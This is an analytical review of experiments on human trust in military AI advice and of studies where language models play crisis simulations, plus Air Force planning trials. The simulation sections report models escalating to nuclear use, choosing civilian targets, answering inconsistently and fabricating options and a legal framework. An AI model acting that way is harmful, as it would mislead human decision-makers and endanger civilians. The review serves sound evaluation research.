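In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only on the easier pictures, where participants could check the advice for themselves.

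Cadets switched to a wrong answer recommended by AI in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent, which the study counted as automation bias. It counted failing to switch to a right answer recommended by AI as algorithm aversion, and the rates were almost the same, at 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public.

The cadets' percentages are shares of 516 trials, which is about the number of easy pictures on which they received any AI advice, right or wrong. About half the advice was wrong, so cadets must have followed roughly 8 per cent of the wrong advice, and the public about 18 per cent. A regression on only the trials with wrong advice gives nearly the same rates, 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

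The aversion figures change more. Cadets received correct advice from the AI about 258 times, and the study counted 229 of these cases, or nearly nine in ten, as aversion. But the cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly without help, so in most of the 229 cases they had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. Their finding that aversion was far more common than bias in both groups therefore seems to result largely from how they counted.

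The difference in automation bias looks real, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets better judges of when to trust it. West Point teaches all cadets about AI, and the cadets averaged 0.41 on the index of AI background, compared with 0.25 for the public.

However, the gap between cadets and the public remained after the regression controlled for AI background. People with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice. The regression tested only for a linear relationship, so it could have missed a curve like the one Horowitz and Kahn describe. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets. General military training might have protected them, but the study had no group of cadets without that training for comparison.

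Selection is an obvious alternative explanation. West Point chooses its students, and 45 per cent of the cadets invited completed the survey. The cadets were also much better at the task than the public, who got 52 per cent of the practice pictures right. Practice scores didn't predict errors in the regression either, but five pictures give only a rough measure of skill. Cadets may also have paid more attention than members of a survey panel, which would help them reject bad advice.

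Age can't explain much of the difference between the groups, since the cadets averaged 22.8 years and the public 22.1. The date might, because the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots and their mistakes had become familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. That is true, but the experiment measured willingness to believe an AI, which could well have changed in three years. The public also came from nine countries, while the cadets all came from one academy.

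A study could separate these explanations by testing cadets when they arrive at West Point and again after their AI instruction, with students at another selective university as a comparison. If training is responsible, only the cadets should improve.

The study offers little evidence of how people behave under pressure. Cadets took a median of 12 minutes to answer a voluntary survey and earned a few bonus points for finishing it, regardless of accuracy. Stress could make people rely on a machine or ignore it. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

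They also find it encouraging that cadets switched nearly twice as often when the aid was described as extensively tested, while the public made no such distinction. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is true. In this experiment, though, both kinds of aid were equally likely to be wrong, so the description was no guide to accuracy. An officer who relies on a supplier's account of its testing is in a similar position if that account is overstated.

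### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI system for military targeting and tested its effect on combat decisions. According to the abstract, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier quotes in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, or distrust of the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and civilian property).

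*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same work, which the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky did with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias in this setting, but warns against relying too much on a single study.

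"Israeli military personnel" is a broad description. Israel's forces depend on conscripts and reservists as well as career officers, and most of them have never approved a target, so the 2,015 participants should not be treated as targeting officers. Their background is still much closer to the task than the general public's, and the sample is large for a military experiment.

The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes a plan to have military personnel assess target intelligence produced by either AI or human analysts, and to see which they defer to more. If people approve fewer strikes based on AI intelligence, they trust the AI less than they trust an analyst. Whether they trust it too little depends on how often the AI and the analyst are right.

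Comparing how often officers approve targets from an AI system and from human analysts can't show whether they approve too many of the AI's targets or too few. Suppose they approve 80 per cent of the AI's targets and 95 per cent of the analysts'. If 60 per cent of the AI's targets and 90 per cent of the analysts' are correct, the officers show a preference for people but still approve too many of the AI's targets. If 95 per cent of the AI's targets are correct, the same approval rates mean the officers are rejecting many correct ones.

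According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features, which show a user part of the basis for a recommendation, reduced aversion and led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. This is encouraging because an officer who can see the evidence can check it. But explanations can also make people trust wrong advice, so this remedy needs a separate test on false recommendations.

This matters more for LLMs, which can invent the explanation as well as the claim. Suppose a model identifies a house as a command post because three intercepted calls came from it. That detail helps the officer if the calls exist, but if they don't, it makes the falsehood more convincing unless the officer checks the intercepts. Shereshevsky's account of the replica targeting system concerns how people respond to its recommendations, which could be wrong because of bad data or misclassification as easily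 as because of fabricated text.

### Australian cadets behind a remote gun

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a paper by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues for the Australian Army Research Centre, describes two rounds of a choice experiment in 2024. Officer cadets in Australia had to decide whether to fire. The experiment varied several features of the situation at once to find out which affected their choices.

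The cadets played a gunner with a remote weapon, 500 metres from a reconnaissance team they had to protect. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger came into view, and either clicked to shoot or let the clip run out. In half the clips, the stranger brought out a rifle or other gun, and in the rest a camera or phone. A third of the clips carried a correct text label like those vision AI produces, a third carried a wrong label and a third had none. The researchers also varied the stranger's clothing in one set of clips and gender in the other.

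The first round, with 54 cadets, showed no effect of the labels. The researchers suspected that the pictures were too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred them for a second round with 27 other cadets. The labels still had no statistically significant effect.

| Share of decisions that were correct | Correct label | No label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear footage, 54 cadets | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
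| Blurred footage, 27 cadets | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

The samples are too small to rule out a moderate effect. Each figure for the blurred footage is based on about 108 decisions. A rough calculation, treating the decisions as independent, suggests that the true difference between correct and wrong labels could be more than 10 percentage points in either direction. For the clear footage, the margin is about 8 points either way. So labels don't seem to have dominated the cadets' decisions, but they may still have made a difference.

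Most of the mistakes involved an oddly shaped camera. In the statistical model's reference case, the footage was clear, the stranger wore military clothing and the label was wrong. Cadets in that case made the right decision 94 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only 32 per cent of the time when the stranger had the camera, which means they usually shot someone holding a camera. With blurred footage, the figures were 87 and 20 per cent.

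Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report that 96.1 per cent of decisions were correct for withholding fire and 68.9 per cent for shooting, which they interpret as a tendency to hesitate before shooting. But these percentages seem to be shares of the cadets' own decisions, which would mean that cadets were nearly always right when they held fire and wrong almost a third of the time when they fired. That pattern fits people who shot too readily, and it agrees with the results for the camera. An accurate label could have prevented a mistaken shooting when the stranger held a camera, if the cadet trusted it. However, the model estimates a single effect of labels across armed and unarmed strangers, so it can't show whether correct labels helped in that case.

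Cadets were also very confident, even when they were wrong, and they were more confident with blurred footage than with clear footage. Many said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. The researchers describe trust in AI as fragile, but half of the labels in this experiment were wrong, so cadets who decided to ignore them had judged the system correctly. For future experiments, the researchers recommend labels that are right 80 per cent of the time, which would better test whether one visible error causes people to ignore a useful system.

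As in the aircraft task, the errors were wrong labels for something on the screen. A cadet could compare the label with the object, although the camera shows that looking wasn't always enough. The experiment may provide some evidence about operators who use drones with vision AI, but it provides very little about a staff officer who reads a fluent paragraph about a place no one in the headquarters can see.

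### What senior officers say they trust

Cadets have not yet held the jobs in which they would approve plans. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of much more senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge hypothetical options whose features vary at random. It asked about AI for strategic decisions, where leaders debate whether to use force.

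Officers trusted AI more if it had a non-lethal purpose, high precision, some human control and regulatory oversight, particularly international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically.

It is good evidence about what officers want from an AI system, but it contained no wrong advice for them to catch. Stated trust can also fail to predict behaviour. In the West Point study, cadets and the public reported almost the same average trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet the public followed wrong advice about twice as often. An officer who wants human control may still approve a false sentence at the end of a long shift.

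### Training people to argue with the machine

Most of these experiments measured a tendency without trying to change it. A doctoral dissertation on cyber-intelligence work tested three remedies on 156 participants. The remedies were adversarial questioning (roughly, making the analyst challenge the AI's conclusion), generating alternative scenarios, and using aids for reasoning about probability. A control group received no remedy. The tasks involved intercepted signals, imagery or open sources, and varied in ambiguity.

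Adversarial questioning worked best, raising decision accuracy by 13 percentage points over the control group. It helped more when the evidence was ambiguous. This is plausible, because an analyst who has to look for reasons a claim might be false is more likely to open its source. The method would also suit a headquarters, since staffs already assign people to argue the enemy's side in planning.

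The gain of 1.3 standard deviations is reason for caution because it is very large for a change in how people approach a task, and an even split would have put only 39 people in each group. Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether participants caught more wrong advice, accepted more right advice or both.

The dissertation also included 50 exercises in which one team attacked and another defended. Detection averaged 0.71 for analysts and AI together, compared with 0.46 for analysts alone and 0.39 for AI alone. If these are the shares of attacks detected, and the analysts' and the AI's misses were independent, the pair should have detected about 0.67. They did slightly better than that, whereas partners in experiments on shared monitoring usually do worse. Another research group should repeat both results before an armed force bases its training on them. For now, the results are a reason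 to try adversarial questioning, which requires little beyond the analyst's time.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement about whether soldiers trust machines too much or too little comes from measuring different things.

| Study | Participants | What the AI supplied | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Friend-or-foe label | Changes of answer after advice |
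| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | Friend-or-foe label | Following wrong advice, and not switching to right advice |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Targeting recommendation | Combat decisions with a replica targeting system |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 Australian officer cadets | Label on a video | Correct decisions with correct, wrong and no labels |
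| Lushenko | Senior US officers | None (descriptions of AI systems) | Stated trust |

The studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. An officer could prefer a human analyst's advice to an AI's, as in the Israeli experiments, and still follow 8 per cent of an AI's wrong advice, as the cadets did. Civilian research has generally found that human-AI teams tend to do worse than the better of the two alone, which is also consistent with too much trust in the AI, too little, or a mixture of both.

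A person who isn't sure about a strike can decline to approve it, so caution and distrust of the machine lead to the same choice. Both are stronger when civilians are nearby. But in air defence, ignoring a correct warning may let a missile hit the ship. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than equally harmful action. If officers share this attitude, they may reject an AI's proposal to strike but accept the lack of a warning when it misses a threat. None of these experiments measured how often people accept a missed threat, and the West Point study couldn't, because participants without advice had no chance to revise their answers.

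The experiments also differed in how much people could see. The Australian cadets had the stranger in front of them and mostly relied on what they saw. Someone who approves a target from a file can't do the same, so headquarters staff are probably more prone to automation bias than a gunner with a camera.

The aids in the aircraft and video experiments were also wrong about half the time. With two possible answers, such an aid is no better than guessing, so the ideal response is to ignore it. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. The 8 per cent figure for cadets could therefore be too low for officers who have seen a system succeed hundreds of times. It could also be too high for officers who have time to check, since the cadets had only a few seconds with each picture.

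None of these experiments tested fabricated text, which is their biggest gap. The US Air Force's planning trials come closer, because officers in them worked with AI on plans.

A direct experiment would give officers summaries written by an LLM, along with the original reports. Perhaps 2 in 100 sentences would be invented, like the air-defence battery at the river crossing, so that participants couldn't expect one on every page. Half the officers would see the model's name, and half would be told that a colleague wrote the summary. The researchers would record how many false and true sentences each officer struck out, and how long it took. This would show whether officers distrust AI and whether their distrust helps them find its errors.

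### Why distrust doesn't catch errors

The Israeli result is reassuring only if officers who distrust AI reject its false recommendations at a higher rate than its true ones. Otherwise, the officers avoid rubber-stamping targets, but the targets they approve are no more likely to be correct.

Suppose an AI system proposes 100 targets, 10 of them false. An officer who distrusts the system, but can't tell which targets are false, rejects half the list. On average, this removes 5 false targets and 45 true ones, leaving 50 approved targets, 5 of them false. The detection rate has risen from zero to 50 per cent, but 10 per cent of the approved targets are still false, the same share as before the review.

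A second officer opens the evidence behind each proposal and rejects 8 of the 10 false targets and 9 of the 90 true ones. This officer approves 83 targets, more than the distrustful officer, and the share of false targets falls to 2.4 per cent (2 of 83).

The distrustful officer prevents some wrongful strikes because fewer strikes take place. That benefit disappears if the commander wants a fixed number of targets. If the order is for 50 and the officer rejects half of the proposals, the staff will ask the system for 100, and 5 of the 50 strikes will hit false targets, the same number as if the officer had approved the first 50 without reading them.

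AI also makes it easy to ask for more targets. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human-led process finds 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day. At that rate, the system would produce 18,250 in a year. If officers rejected nine out of ten, they would still approve 1,825, about 18 times as many as the human-led process found. If even 1 per cent of those were false, there would be about 18 wrongful strikes.

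Aversion that grows with expected civilian harm is more useful than general distrust. If officers decline the strikes that would kill the most bystanders, fewer people die when the intelligence is wrong, even if the officers never identify an error. But this restraint depends on the estimate of harm. If the AI has falsely reported that a building is empty, the officer will expect little harm and have less reason to hesitate.

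## Crisis simulations: language models as strategic advisers

Establishing what an enemy intends is much harder than finding out whether a building is empty, which an officer can do with a drone and enough time. If a government asks why a neighbour has moved two brigades to the border, the answer depends on the intentions of the neighbour's leaders, who may not have written them down or even decided what to do. An LLM can still give a fluent answer, but there may be no record to check it against.

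Suppose the model's answer is that the neighbour called up its reservists on Monday and is planning a limited attack, and that the government should threaten air strikes. If there was no call-up, that claim is a hallucination, which an adviser could discover by checking the intelligence reports. The claim about the attack is a forecast, which can turn out wrong even if the answer contains no invented facts. The threat is a recommendation, so it is neither true nor false, but the model may have an escalatory preference, meaning that it recommends threats more readily than the government would like. The model may also be inconsistent and recommend waiting if the adviser asks again.

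Researchers who simulate crises have mostly measured language models' preferences and inconsistency, so their results are weak evidence of how often models invent facts. Factual tests measure that better.

### Models that escalate

Much of this research follows *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In its game, which *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) also describes, eight AI agents each ran a country for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions. According to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, all five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The model that escalated most was the only one not trained on human ratings. This suggests that such training restrains models, but one model is not enough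 to establish it.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Random accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen, and the opponent saw only the result.

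The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. The models never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, even when they were losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The samples are small, and each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

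The rules also encouraged escalation. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a side that gained enough won the game. One scenario included a warning to the rising power that its opportunity might not come again. The lack of concessions is still striking, but a model trying to win had little reason to concede.

Payne didn't count invented facts, but did record wrong forecasts. In one game, GPT-5.2 had mostly held back for 18 turns. On the last turn, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini's forecast was wrong, but it wasn't a hallucination, because 18 turns of evidence supported it. In another game, Gemini predicted a nuclear threat and the result was again all-out war. Payne treats this as a serious misjudgement, but GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, which an accident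 escalated to all-out war. The forecast was fairly close to the move GPT-5.2 chose, so an adviser who judged it by the outcome would draw the wrong lesson about the model.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examines the targets that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose in 90 simulated conflicts set in three regions. International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish military objects from civilian ones. All three models broke this rule by choosing civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The average score for a strike's expected civilian harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

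These choices did not result from misidentifying the targets. A military lawyer could object to a civilian target after reading a single answer, but the growing tolerance for harm would be harder to notice because each strike might look only slightly worse than the last.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with multiple-choice questions instead of a game. The benchmark comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that also builds planning tools for the US military. Experts wrote 400 scenarios on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and inserting different countries into them produced 66,473 questions.

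When the only options were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia. GPT-4o and Claude chose force in fewer than 17 per cent of scenarios, according to WBHM's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*. When making a threat was also an option, Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly recommended that, so a staff that asks only whether to use force may get more warlike advice than one that also offers a milder option.

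In this benchmark, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini would also sometimes "hallucinate additional options", as Jensen and colleagues put it, and the researchers had to code such answers by hand. Anyone who has the original list can spot an added option immediately.

None of this establishes that models are more warlike than people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The first version had 107 expert players. Models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether they simulated a discussion among the players or just stated what a team would do. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a report from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes a Taiwan Strait game, adapted from one developed at Stanford,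 in which people were more confrontational than the AI. The human committee threatened force and launched offensive cyber operations, while the AI gave more defensive advice on the same crisis.

### Different answers to the same crisis

Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, had five models respond to a crisis in free text and measured how much each model's answers differed in meaning. For all five, the answers differed far more than rewording alone would explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini the most. Answers varied less when the models had to respond to a specific incident, possibly because fewer responses were reasonable.

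Newer models have the same problem. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios, about half of them on nuclear escalation. Each model answered every version of each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force.

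All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. This happened least with Gemini 3.1 Pro (13 per cent) and most with DeepSeek-V3.2 (42 per cent). The researchers shuffled the options each time, but an option's position had little effect on a model's choice, so most of the variation probably comes from randomness in how models generate text.

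A model can be consistent without being cautious. Gemini was the most consistent on escalation, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers. Across the eight models, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 per cent for GLM-4.7.

The models' advice also varied by country. In otherwise identical scenarios, they recommended nuclear options to North Korea 31 per cent of the time and to the United States 10 per cent. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of these differences may be appropriate, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. But an adviser normally sees only the answers for their own country and has no reason to suspect a difference.

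Language can matter even more. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese, with 30 runs in each language.

Claude launched in 40 per cent of the English runs when its side was already winning. Adding an instruction to reason only in English raised this to 93 per cent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it launched in 37 per cent. The prompt was in English and the facts of the crisis were the same in all three versions. Language made little difference to GPT-5.2 and three other models, which launched almost every time in every language.

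### What an adviser can notice

The table separates what these studies found about invention, preference and inconsistency.

| Study | Invented facts | Escalatory preference | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Not the focus | All five models escalated | Escalation was hard to predict |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Not the focus | Differed from experts on about half of the actions | Aggressiveness changed with the instructions |
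| Shrivastava and colleagues | Not the focus | Not the focus | All five models were inconsistent |
| Jensen and colleagues, 2025 | Some models added options | Three models often recommended force to the US and Britain | Choices changed with the options offered |
| Drinkall | Not the focus | All three models chose civilian targets | Not the focus |
| Payne | Not counted, but some forecasts were wrong | Tactical nuclear use in 95% of games | GPT-5.2 changed under deadlines |
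| Jensen and colleagues, 2026 | Not counted | Nuclear options in 8% to 23% of answers | Five answers agreed on 43% of escalation questions |
| Touchent | Not counted | Most models usually launched | Some models changed with the language |

An adviser can find an invented fact in a single answer if the answer states the fact and the adviser has the documents to check it. An adviser can also spot contradictions. In one of Payne's games, Gemini wrote that the opponent's empty threats might hide preparations for a strategic strike, then forecast something milder, and a careful reader could have questioned the inconsistency.

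An adviser cannot detect a model's inconsistency from a single answer. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five and something milder otherwise. An adviser who asks once may assume the model would always give the same advice. If the adviser asks twice, there is a 32 per cent chance (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) of getting both kinds of advice. That chance rises to 67 per cent with five answers and 89 per cent with ten. Software could ask ten times and show the adviser how much the answers vary, much as semantic entropy does for factual questions.

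Asking the same question repeatedly won't reveal a stable preference, though, because advice looks reliable when a model recommends a threat ten times out of ten. Finding the preference requires testing the model on many different scenarios and comparing its answers with those of other models or human experts. An armed force would have to do this before a crisis, because an adviser won't have time during one.

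### When invention is useful

Military staffs sometimes want ideas instead of facts. In a war game, for example, someone has to invent events. *Snow Globe* (2025), an article in a CIA journal, describes software in which LLMs invent them in response to the players' decisions. The LLMs can also play many automated games to look for possible outcomes, and inconsistency helps here because repeating an identical game would reveal nothing new.

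A model can also invent what an enemy might say. In November 2025, 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives simulated a crisis near Svalbard, in the Arctic, with ChatGPT playing Russia. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that the model fabricated a legal framework to justify Russia's presence in the disputed area. The framework was plausible enough that the players debated how to challenge it. Russia might well make a similar argument, so debating it was useful practice.

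It's less clear how much models widen the range of options. Jensen and colleagues reran some questions from the nuclear benchmark with "None of the above" as an extra choice. Models chose it in 40 of 136 answers, but those answers mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. In arms control, all 14 answers that rejected the listed options proposed conditional cooperation, a sensible choice that the original list had left out. But the models in Payne's games never tried a concession. Experts who reviewed the Svalbard game thought ChatGPT was more rational and predictable than the Kremlin. ChatGPT never made a direct nuclear threat or used a private channel between leaders. Staff who relied on it for ideas could miss the moves they most need to prepare for.

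The players knew that ChatGPT was playing Russia, so the false legal framework did no harm during the game, but it could do harm later. If an officer's notes listed "Russia's legal framework for the platform" without mentioning ChatGPT, and the notes ended up in a shared folder, a grounded model searching the folder months later for material on Svalbard could report that Russia has such a framework and cite the notes. The sentence would match its source, so a reviewer who checked only the link would approve it. A similar loss of provenance seems possible wherever chatbot text enters ordinary files, as the claim about a Chinese ship's cargo did in 2026.

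A headquarters can reduce this risk by keeping war-game documents out of the files that grounded models search. It can also have someone list the factual premises behind each idea and trace them to their sources before the idea goes into a factual document. A lawyer could establish fairly quickly that the legal framework doesn't exist. But if the premise is that Russia will back down when NATO boards the platform, the staff have no source to check. They can only label it an assumption and record that it came from a model.

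AI-generated scenarios may influence leaders' judgment even when they are clearly labelled. *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (2026) argues that such scenarios change how people imagine and interpret the future. A leader who has read ten vivid accounts of a surprise attack may think such an attack is more likely, even though nobody presented the accounts as predictions. This argument is theoretical, and the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

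### How far the results carry over

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, and its results show how much the set-up matters.

| Test | Set-up | How often GPT-5.2 chose to use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues, 2026 | One choice from five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Long game that rewards escalation | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same rules and a time limit | 100% of games |
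| Touchent | One move, with certain victory and no retaliation | 93% to 100% of runs |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because a long game offers many chances to use a weapon and a single question offers only one. Still, this evidence doesn't clearly show GPT-5.2 to be either hawkish or dovish. The Svalbard game also suggests that how a model acts depends on the setup. Its prompt included a penalty for escalation, and ChatGPT kept its pressure below the threshold of open conflict. An armed force therefore needs to test a model with the prompts, documents and tools that its staff will use.

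Newer versions have already replaced the tested models, as Payne expected. They may be more or less likely to escalate than their predecessors, so the older results are more useful for deciding what to test than for describing current systems.

When models play crisis simulations without people, they aren't advising anyone. A reply to Payne in War on the Rocks (2026), an online security publication, calls it a "category error" to treat such games as war games, which are a way of studying how people think. This is a good objection to using the results to predict what human leaders would do, but a weaker one to using them to look for faults in a possible adviser, since a model could show the same tendencies in the options it drafts for a person. But that person might reject those options, and a game without people can't show how often.

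League and Dawson, also in War on the Rocks, accept that AI players hallucinate with great confidence, especially in long games. They argue that AI players should be judged against human players, not perfection, because humans are also idiosyncratic. The comparison is fair, but most of these studies don't allow it. Neither benchmark by Jensen and colleagues includes human answers, so they can't show how often five experts, or one expert asked five times, would agree.

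### Whether the advice changes human decisions

None of these studies gave a model's strategic advice to some human teams, withheld it from others and measured the difference. In the National Security Institute's Taiwan game, people and AI worked on the crisis in parallel. In the Svalbard game, the model played the enemy. Jensen and colleagues leave the interaction between people and models to future research.

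The closest experiment is by Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University. According to the VCU Wilder School, Whyte ran two large simulations in which military and policy professionals had no AI, AI as a decision-support tool, or AI with authority to make decisions. When the AI had that authority, participants hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence. When it was only a tactical aid, they behaved much as people do in a crisis without AI. This is somewhat worrying, because an aid is the more common arrangement and it seems to have prompted little extra caution. But the experiment didn't vary whether the AI's advice was true, so it can't show whether people caught errors.

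Other experiments tested how experts react to the presence of AI rather than to a particular piece of advice. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games in which how much players knew about a rival's use of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. The players had at least ten years of national-security experience. *Algorithms and Influence* reports two survey experiments in which the use of AI by friendly or rival forces did affect US experts' decisions.

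The nuclear benchmark already contains suitable material for the missing experiment. For about a quarter of the escalation questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in one answer and a non-nuclear option in another. Researchers could split crisis teams into two groups and give each group one of the answers. If the teams' decisions followed the answer they received, random variation in the model's answers would be affecting decisions about nuclear weapons. Researchers could also add an invented troop movement to some of the answers and count how many teams ask for the supporting report.

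## Field trials: the US Air Force's human-machine teaming sprints

The US Air Force's planning trials involve smaller decisions than those in a nuclear crisis, such as which aircraft and weapon to send against a target, and an expert can often tell when an answer is wrong. The trials began in 2025 under the name Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each sprint lasts about two weeks. Software firms and a team of Air Force programmers write tools at an unclassified site in Las Vegas, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft during combat, try the tools and suggest changes. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, according to *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, by a DefenseScoop reporter who watched part of the second sprint. Each sprint in 2025 covered one of these decisions.

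The first sprint, in April 2025, was about working out which actions, from attack to rescue, are possible and permissible in response to something on the battlefield. American and Canadian battle managers went through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with the new tools. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official press release, reports that average decision time fell to a seventh and that the software's errors were "on par with human error", but gives no figure for either error rate. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the same order of events, so the staff had some practice before they received the tools. Practice is unlikely to make people seven times faster, but it could easily hide a small change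 in accuracy.

### DASH-2 and the infrared weapon

DASH-2, in July 2025, focused on weapon matching. Six firms and the Air Force programmers each built a tool that read incoming orders and ranked the available weapons and platforms, often with reasons. Final demonstrations compared crews working alone with crews using the tools. The software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds, and its accuracy was "on par" with people's, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*.

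Major General Robert Claude, a senior member of the programme, gave a less flattering account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. People took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, and the software took about 8 seconds to produce ten, but some of the software's plans weren't viable. His example was a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from the weapon's sensor.

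Both accounts can be true. "On par" would be a poor result if the crews also made many mistakes, and the Air Force didn't publish the crews' error rate.

The speed figures leave out the time needed to find such mistakes. Cutting the time from 16 minutes to 8 seconds is a 120-fold gain. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compares options per second and reports a 400-fold gain, while Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. If a person then spent 72 seconds reviewing each of the ten options, the time that Maven's claimed capacity would allow a staff of 20, the review would take 12 minutes. That would use up most of the time saved, but the crew would have ten reviewed options instead of three unreviewed ones.

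Two firms' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour. At 10 seconds per option, one person would need almost 17 hours to look at 6,000. A battle manager will presumably read only the first few, so the most useful figure would be the error rate among the top-ranked options, which the published results don't include.

The infrared plan is better described as missing a constraint than as a hallucination, the term The War Zone's headline uses for the mistakes. A hallucination would be a false statement, such as a claim that the sky was clear when the weather report showed cloud. General Claude described software that hadn't taken the weather into account. Everything the plan stated, including the weapon's range and the target's position, could still have been true. If the tool had added that the weapon suited the conditions, that statement would have been a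 hallucination.

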